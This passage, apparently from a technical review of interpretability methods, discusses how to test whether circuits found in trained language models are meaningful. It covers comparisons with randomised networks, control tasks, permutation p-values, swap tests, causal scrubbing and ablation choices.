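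Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes unless the data show a clear departure from the ideal. A poor circuit could therefore pass if the test uses too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real departures.

They also compared the four circuits from trained models with 100 random circuits, built by adding random paths from input to output. The IOI and year circuits matched the full model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. These published circuits are clearly not arbitrary parts of their models, though most fell well short of the ideal.

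Removing the circuits gave less clear results. All four removals did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage. For the IOI and year tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened only with corrupted-input ablation. With that method, removing everything presumably gives the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while removing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

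All of these comparisons are within the trained model. They can show that one part is better than others, but not whether a search would have found an equally good part in an untrained network.

### Choosing how to randomise the network

Running the same search on a random network gives the null model the same chance to benefit from selection. The difficulty is deciding what to randomise, because each choice tests something different. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options, which apply to circuits as follows:

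- Redrawing every weight tests whether training contributed anything at all.
- Redrawing everything except the embeddings tests whether the embeddings already contained the useful information.
- Redrawing one block tests whether the result depends on that block.
- Rotating a layer's signals at random keeps their information but breaks their match with later weights, so it tests whether the particular directions matter.
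- Using a checkpoint from early in training tests whether the result depends on what the model learned later.

The paper demonstrates the first two options with probes. Probes for sentiment clearly beat guessing on every layer of trained BERT, but on none of them did significantly better than probes on 100 fully random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it remains after passing through random layers, as in the tests on reset BERT.

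A third experiment used the language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers had processed the embeddings, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, but anyone comparing them only with guessing would have credited them with everything the embeddings supplied.

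The most detailed comparison of randomisation schemes concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal signal as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a latent, corresponds to a concept the model uses. A common way to score a latent is to have a language model describe what activates it, then test whether the description helps to identify the words that activate it.

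Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the normal trained model with four alternatives:

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn, including embeddings | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Random, matched in the same way |
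| Redrawn, excluding embeddings | Random, matched as above | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original values before training | Original values before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise every time a word appears |

In the largest model, the description scores for the trained version overlapped with those for the three versions with random weights, while the noise control scored near chance. If Heap and colleagues had used only the noise control, the scores would have seemed to reflect what the model had learned. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the signal were also broadly similar for trained and random weights.

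The two redrawn versions were closer to the trained model than the step-0 version. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because redrawing kept the overall size of the trained weights. A circuit study that uses only step-0 copies could therefore mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learned structure. This is a good reason to use redrawn copies with matched weight sizes as the main comparison and step-0 copies as a second one.

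The description scores did separate trained from random models better at 70 million parameters, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess. They also measured how many different words activated each latent. In trained models, later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of words, whereas latents in random models usually responded to one or a few words at every depth. Trained models therefore had more abstract features, but the usual scores didn't reflect this. Researchers could miss similar differences between circuits if they compare only accuracy and size.

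Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. These autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying concepts from single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted changes to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). In one version the directions were not fully random, since training could turn each by up to 37 degrees. This comparison tests whether the autoencoder needs training, not whether the language model does, so it cannot replace a comparison with random copies of the model.

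### Arbitrary control tasks

Another option is to keep the trained model and change the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for probes that label parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every context, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

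They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with the large hidden layer can memorise almost anything, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

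Control tasks can also reveal differences that a comparison with an untrained network misses. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. On random tags, the probe scored only about 65% on the second layer, against 76% on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the second layer makes individual words harder to recognise, so the probe must have used something else that ELMo had learned. Without the control task, the similar part-of-speech scores could suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing useful about parts of speech.

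For circuits, a researcher could randomly assign each name in the IOI prompts one of two unrelated words and search for a circuit that outputs the assigned word. Ten names would be too few, because even a mask over whole heads could store the answers. With 1,000 names, a search with 700 bits of capacity almost certainly couldn't get every answer right, so a high score on the real task would be more informative.

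*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers point out that a model's signals can contain the information needed for a control task, such as which word it has just read, so high control accuracy doesn't have to come from the probe.

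The same applies to masks, so it helps to run both tasks on both the trained model and reset copies. If the search does well on the control task in the trained model but fails in the copies, the mask must be using something the model learned, such as how to tell names apart. If the search succeeds everywhere, the mask is probably flexible enough to supply most of the answer.

### A protocol for comparing searches

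The following procedure combines these lessons:

1. Choose the task, prompts, loss, ablation and granularity before seeing any results. The loss should measure error against the correct answers or the trained model's output.
2. Make $m$ reset copies, and report exactly which weights changed and how.
3. Run the same search on the trained model and every copy, with the same tuning and computing budget. If the trained model gets 256 searches with different settings, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, each copy should get 256 too.
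4. Measure the loss on new prompts for a range of circuit sizes, and compare the whole curves.
5. Count the copies that do at least as well as the trained model, using a measure chosen in advance. If there are $r$ of them, report

$$p=\frac{r+1}{m+1}$$

Comparing whole curves of loss against circuit size keeps the result from depending on which size is chosen. Suppose the trained model needs 10 units to reach a loss of 0.15 and the copies need 30, but all reach the same loss with 100 units. The difference would be large in a test at 10 units but absent at 100. For step 5, the measure could be the number of units needed to reach 0.15.

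The formula follows from ranking the trained model among its $m$ copies. If training made no difference to the search, the trained model would be equally likely to have any of the $m+1$ ranks, and the probability that $r$ or fewer copies do at least as well would be $(r+1)/(m+1)$. With 19 copies and none doing as well, $p = 1/20 = 0.05$.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the simpler fraction $r/m$ is wrong. It gives a p-value of zero when no copy does as well, but a handful of copies can't rule out chance completely. It also produces too many false alarms. With 20 copies, $r/m$ is at most 0.05 when $r$ is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. In their genetics example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each would give about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

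Nineteen copies are enough to test one circuit at the 0.05 level. A researcher who tests 20 circuits at that level should expect about one false alarm. The usual correction divides 0.05 by 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025 and requires at least 399 copies.

The trained model also needs repeated searches, because one result may be unrepresentative. Chen and colleagues found that a gradient-based search with no built-in randomness was sensitive to which names appeared in the IOI prompts, although the choice of names is irrelevant to the task. Taking the median over several sets of names, for both the trained model and the copies, would reduce this sensitivity.

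*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes tests against random networks as needing fairly little compute, since they don't require retraining the model. This is true for gradient scores. Learned masks need much more compute, and testing 19 copies as well as the original makes the whole experiment take 20 times as much.

The same paper calls beating a random network "a low bar", and the size of the gap is often more informative than the p-value. In the speech experiments of Wei, Dunbar and Penn, for example, the search on one random version of HuBERT achieved about 87% of the trained circuit's advantage over guessing on the vowel task. If it did equally well on 19 random versions, the p-value would be 0.05 despite the small gap.

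### A screw among scraps of metal

Some people doubt that random networks should affect how we interpret trained ones. They argue that finding working circuits in random networks doesn't show that circuits in trained networks are accidental. Someone who searches through enough randomly shaped scraps of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but we can still learn something about a real screw's purpose by looking at it.

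The objection is right that one accidental success proves little about other cases. But we can usually trust that a screw is a screw because scraps that work as screws are rare, and we don't normally search through millions of scraps to find one. Circuit search does look through an enormous number of combinations, so we need to know how often it succeeds by accident.

Suppose that half of the tasks studied have a real mechanism in the model, and that search finds a good circuit for 95% of them. If search also finds a good circuit for 1% of the other tasks, a good circuit has a 99% chance of coming from a task with a real mechanism. If search finds one for 80% of the other tasks, that chance is only 54%, barely above the 50% chance before the search.

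Reset copies help estimate this rate of accidental success, but they may underestimate it because a trained model with no mechanism for a task still contains many useful signals that a search can recombine, as happened with the nonsense task. Control tasks and early checkpoints detect this better.

If a circuit clearly outperforms matched reset copies, we can reasonably conclude that the trained weights matter to its performance. But they may matter only because they contain parts that the search can easily use to build a circuit, and that circuit may do something different when the whole model runs.

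The three-unit network contained a unit that could do the task alone but contributed nothing to the full network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units can each do the task alone and both contribute. The input is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's output on both inputs, and would score higher than copies in which it no longer receives the input. But when the input is 0 and A is set to 1, the full network outputs 1 while the circuit containing only B predicts 0, so B alone is not the whole mechanism.

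## Which tests show what a circuit does while the whole model runs?

An untrained network doesn't do the task, so no part of it can be responsible for doing the task. A search may still find a subnetwork that sorts photographs or picks the right name once the rest of the network is removed. That subnetwork has standalone performance but no in-context function for the task. A test of in-context function therefore has to involve the intact model, for example by changing one part of it, recording its internal signals or predicting its output.

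### Removing the circuit from the model

In the simplest test, which reverses the usual experiment, researchers ablate the circuit, leave everything else running and measure how much worse the model does. This rules out circuits that could do the task but contribute nothing to the model's performance. An untrained network already scores at chance, and it still does after any part is removed.

The test can understate a circuit's role, because other parts may take over, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do.

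A large drop is also hard to interpret. Removing the $b^2$ circuit of Lepori and colleagues wrecked the model even though that circuit did not compute $b^2$. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. It splits the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces and looks for the ones that help the model continue "< u , v" with a closing angle bracket. Removing all but one of the relevant output pieces in the last attention layer lowered the bracket's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining piece destroyed the prediction, but probably because that piece sets the usual size of many later signals.

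The model's new predictions after a removal can be more informative than the size of the drop. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed two pieces from later MLP layers, the probability of the angle bracket fell to 0.046, and the model favoured other closing marks, such as a round bracket. General damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific error. As a further check, the statistical tests of Shi and colleagues compare the drop with the effect of removing random circuits.

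### Comparing each unit's activity in isolation and in the full run

Another test runs the same prompts through the isolated circuit and the intact model, then checks whether each circuit unit's outputs agree between the two. Correlation across prompts is one possible measure, since it ignores harmless shifts in baseline or scale. The test rules out circuits whose units change roles when the rest of the model is removed, as some did in the pruned weight-sparse models.

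A subnetwork of individual weights in a random network will usually fail such a test. In the edge-popup example, the neuron's input is 0.9 in the subnetwork but 0.3 in the whole network, because the whole network includes the two edges that the subnetwork deletes. The signals on those edges vary with the network's input, so the gap varies too, and later layers add further differences.

Whole heads can pass more easily. A first-layer head reads only the embeddings, so its output is the same in both runs, even in a random transformer. The test also doesn't measure what happens to a unit's output afterwards, so a unit can behave identically in both runs even if later parts of the model cancel its output or don't use it.

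### Swapping activations between inputs

A swap test checks for a specific effect on the output. A language model should continue "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Suppose the hypothesis is that one unit tells the rest of the model whether the subject is singular or plural. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the plural sentence, called the source, and record the unit's output.
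2. Run the model on the singular sentence, called the base, but give the unit its recorded output.
3. Let everything else run normally, and compare the model's answer with the one that the hypothesis predicts, here "are".

Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of sentence pairs for which the prediction is right. Under the theory behind this test, from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a network implements an algorithm when corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects.

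The swap test rules out units that carry information the model never uses, such as the signals from which linear probes could read $b^2$. Swaps that merely damage the model are also less likely to pass, because the output has to change to one particular answer. If the units are fixed in advance, swaps in a random network will change its output arbitrarily, so accuracy should stay near chance.

A swap can miss a real variable, however, if the model spreads that variable over many units. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that rewrites the hidden state $h$ (all the numbers at one layer and position) as a new list of the same length. They swap some entries $S$ of the new list and convert the result back:

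$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{S},\; \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the predicted answers as likely as possible. In most studies, $\phi$ can only rotate the hidden state.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that swap tests become meaningless if the map may be arbitrarily complex. For any algorithm and any network, some map gives perfect swap accuracy, provided that:

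- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that produces it;
- the network's neurons can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for a trained language model. Random transformers also almost always meet the condition about different hidden states, if we ignore rounding.

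The proof works because each input has its own hidden state, so the hidden state identifies the input. A complex enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and produce a hidden state that makes the remaining layers give this answer. The network only needs a distinct hidden state for each input and some way to produce each output.

A random network does not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover it, but Sutter and colleagues found that random networks can pass the test anyway. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Their hypothesised algorithm works out whether the sentence repeats the first or the second name, then answers with the other one. They swapped the variable for which name is repeated at the middle layer, using a small reversible neural network as the map.

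Randomly initialised models of every size reached perfect swap accuracy, although only the two largest sizes learn the task when trained. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect swap accuracy at every stage of training. With linear maps, swap accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

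These scores came from prompts that the researchers had not used to train the map. But accuracy was low when the test prompts also contained new names, so the map had evidently learned something about particular names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a central part in such studies. They have no general rule for how complex a map should be, but they suggest linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise an explicit trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy.

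*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for linear maps. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. It would also be useful to train the same kind of map on reset copies of the model as a check.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Yet a linear map can make it look as though the subject's gender determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

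For example, suppose the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along another direction in the hidden state is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then has the values (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" has (2, −1). A map can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable. Swapping the diagonal part from the second sentence into the first adds 2 to both values, which gives (0, 1). The second value now indicates a plural, so the model writes "are", although both sentences were singular and the model never uses the gender neuron.

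Sutter and colleagues found such false features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high swap accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Circuits made of whole heads or neurons are less prone to this problem because swapping them requires no trained map.

### Causal scrubbing

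A swap test usually checks one variable at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* checks a whole explanation together. If an explanation is right, it should tell us which activations we can exchange between inputs without changing the model's behaviour. The procedure makes those exchanges:

1. State which parts of the model matter for the task and what each one represents.
2. Give every part that supposedly doesn't matter its output from a random other input.
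3. Give every part that does matter its output from another input that agrees on whatever the part represents.
4. Measure how well the model still does the task.

For example, if a head carries only the gender of the first name, replacing its output on "when Rita went home" with its output on "when Mia went home" should not hurt the model's performance. If performance drops, the head was carrying something else that the model uses. This test rules out explanations that include the right parts but are wrong about what those parts do.

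One common score is the percentage of loss recovered. The model's normal loss counts as 100%, and its loss when the answers are unrelated to the inputs counts as 0%. If these losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and the loss after scrubbing is 0.4, the explanation recovers 80%. In an untrained network the two losses are practically the same, so there is no performance to recover and the score is meaningless.

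A high score is impressive only for a specific explanation. If someone claims only that the whole model matters and that its parts represent the entire input, the test permits no exchanges and recovers 100%. Replacing everything outside the circuit also resembles a standalone test with corrupted inputs, so the replaced parts can still cancel each other in ways they don't in the intact model.

### Predicting mistakes on new kinds of input

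Another test is to use the circuit to predict a mistake that nobody has looked for, write down the prediction and then run the intact model. Gao and colleagues did this when they predicted that their model would miscount brackets in long lists. The test rules out circuits that follow a different rule from the model, provided the two rules give different answers on the new inputs. A subnetwork from an untrained network fails immediately because, even if it implies sensible answers to new inputs, the intact network performs at chance.

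This test is weak because different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes. For example, dense models also miscounted brackets in long lists, but nobody has shown that they use the same circuit. The best predictions are ones that don't also follow from rival explanations.

Researchers can make the prediction more specific by editing the model. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece of a weight matrix that was active where their model was about to complete an emoticon such as ":)". They changed what this piece writes, expecting the model to complete emoticons with "o" instead. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. They deliberately chose an easy case, a behaviour that seemed to depend on very few pieces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The edit is still useful evidence about the piece's function because the rest of the model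 was running normally.

### How the replacement changes the verdict

Several of these tests replace part of the model's activity, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Miller and colleagues retested a published circuit that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The original researchers had replaced the values on edges outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues used values from other prompts instead, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero. Those values push the model towards a particular wrong sport, whereas averages mostly remove information. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either replacement, so here the removal test depended less on the choice of replacement than the standalone test did.

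The result also depends on whether the test ablates heads or edges. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablated the heads outside it. Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside it instead and measured nearly 150%, so the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. They also found that some search methods had looked weak only because researchers had defined the correct circuit with one kind of ablation and searched for it with another. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three methods they tested recovered the correct circuits in two compiled models.

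*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component does damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing gives later parts of the model false information, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how important the original component was.

To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

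$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\,M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. Gradient descent approximates $a^*$ well.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement picks among constants, so its average damage cannot be lower than that of the least damaging one. If it picks with equal probability among three constants that do damage of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its average damage is 0.5, while always using the first constant does 0.2.

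Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating single heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as replacing the component's output with its output on a random other prompt, and 33% as much as replacing it with the mean output. Most of the damage in a typical ablation test may therefore come from the replacement value.

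Optimal ablation has the opposite drawback in a standalone test. It made circuits smaller and more accurate, but its constants are optimised on the task. Although a constant cannot carry information about a particular prompt, it can shift later units into a range where they happen to work well. Researchers who compare such a circuit with reset copies should optimise the constants separately for each copy.

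### Removing only some of the rest

A standalone test removes everything outside the circuit at once, which is only one of the combinations of units that could be removed. With 20 units outside the circuit, there are about a million such combinations. If the circuit does the task by itself, the output should stay about the same whichever combination one removes.

The stricter test is much harder to pass because the removed parts may cancel each other. If one pushes towards the right name and another pushes equally hard against it, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does. The test also includes the intact model, where nothing is removed. A subnetwork of an untrained network therefore cannot pass, because it does the task only when enough of the rest of the network is removed.

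Bushnaq and colleagues give another reason for the stricter requirement. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every prompt, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that prompt. Each set would work with all the others removed, but together they would be a lookup table and explain nothing about how the model works. The stricter requirement rules this out because leaving in any combination of the other sets must not change the output.

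Nobody can try every combination, so they sample from them. Each part $c$ gets a mask value

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $g_c$ is 1 for parts in the circuit and 0 for parts outside it. The number $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1, so parts outside the circuit can be fully present, partly present or absent. Stochastic ablation draws $r_c$ at random. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to find the values that disturb the output most. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, had introduced the random version, but random draws can easily miss a rare, harmful combination.

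The newer method uses both kinds of ablation to divide a model's weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of about 205 of them at each token.

They then looked for the pieces that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". An ordinary search, run with everything else removed, found six pieces. A search that also used random and adversarial ablation found 150. The table gives the probability of "her", which is 0.586 in the intact model.

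| What happens outside the circuit | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Everything removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random ablation | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial ablation | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit does very well in the first two rows and gave the right answer for "The lady lost". But it leaves out the pieces that suppress other predictions, so the adversary can let those predictions through. Random ablation did not reveal this problem, and a 14-piece circuit found by a search with random ablation failed the adversarial test just as badly. The larger circuit isn't complete either, since its probability under adversarial ablation is lower than the intact model's.

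On the angle-bracket task, removing the relevant attention output pieces in one early layer lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015 in the intact model. In the isolated circuit, removing the same pieces left the probability at about 1.000, so testing the circuit alone would have suggested they were unnecessary. With adversarial ablation of the circuit's surroundings, removing them lowered the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the intact model. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many circuits found with ordinary masks have the same problem.

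An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test, however. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add random noise of either 0.01 or −0.01. Their sum is usually about 1 in size. The adversary could delete only the negative contributions, raising the sum to about 50 and breaking a circuit that is correct for practical purposes. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of inputs when they evaluate their pieces. The noise differs between inputs, so one set of choices cannot exploit all of it. A test on a single prompt lacks this protection, so some of the six-piece circuit's collapse could be due to noise.

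They also limit the number of steps in the adversary's search, which strongly affects the result. The KL divergence from the intact model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They don't consider complete robustness desirable and have no firm rule for how much is enough. They suggest requiring robustness against the ablations that someone might realistically make, which leaves the threshold for passing to the researcher's judgement.

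### A circuit that passes alone and fails in context

The three-unit network from the beginning shows how these tests can give conflicting results. A and C each output $3x$, and B always outputs the negative of A's output, so either A or C alone reproduces the network's total of $3x$.

| Test | Circuit A | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit | $3x$: pass | $3x$: pass |
| Remove only the circuit | $3x$, no change: fail | 0, the network guesses: pass |
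| Compare the unit's output alone and in the full run | $3x$ both times: pass | $3x$ both times: pass |
| Swap in the unit's output from the opposite input | $3x$, no change: fail | $-3x$, the answer reverses: pass |
| Predict the total for a new input, $x=0.5$ | 1.5, correct: pass | 1.5, correct: pass |
| Remove the most harmful combination of other units | 0, the network guesses: fail | $3x$: pass |

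Circuit A fails the swap test because B reverses whatever A outputs, including the swapped value. In the last row, removing C while keeping B is harmful. The standalone test misses this because it removes both B and C, whose outputs cancel.

Random ablation would often miss it too. If B and C are each present to a random degree between 0 and 1, the probability of the right answer falls below 73% in only about 1 in 18 draws. An adversary can lower that probability to 50%.

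The result of causal scrubbing depends on how precise the explanation is. Suppose the explanation is that only A matters, so B and C can take their outputs from other inputs. If both outputs come from the same input, they cancel and the explanation passes. If they come from separate inputs, the answer is usually wrong in one case out of four, but the correct explanation, that only C matters, then fails just as often because A and B no longer cancel. The test distinguishes the two explanations once the explanation also states that B reads A. B then reverses A's value, so A's contribution always disappears and the network's answer depends entirely on C.
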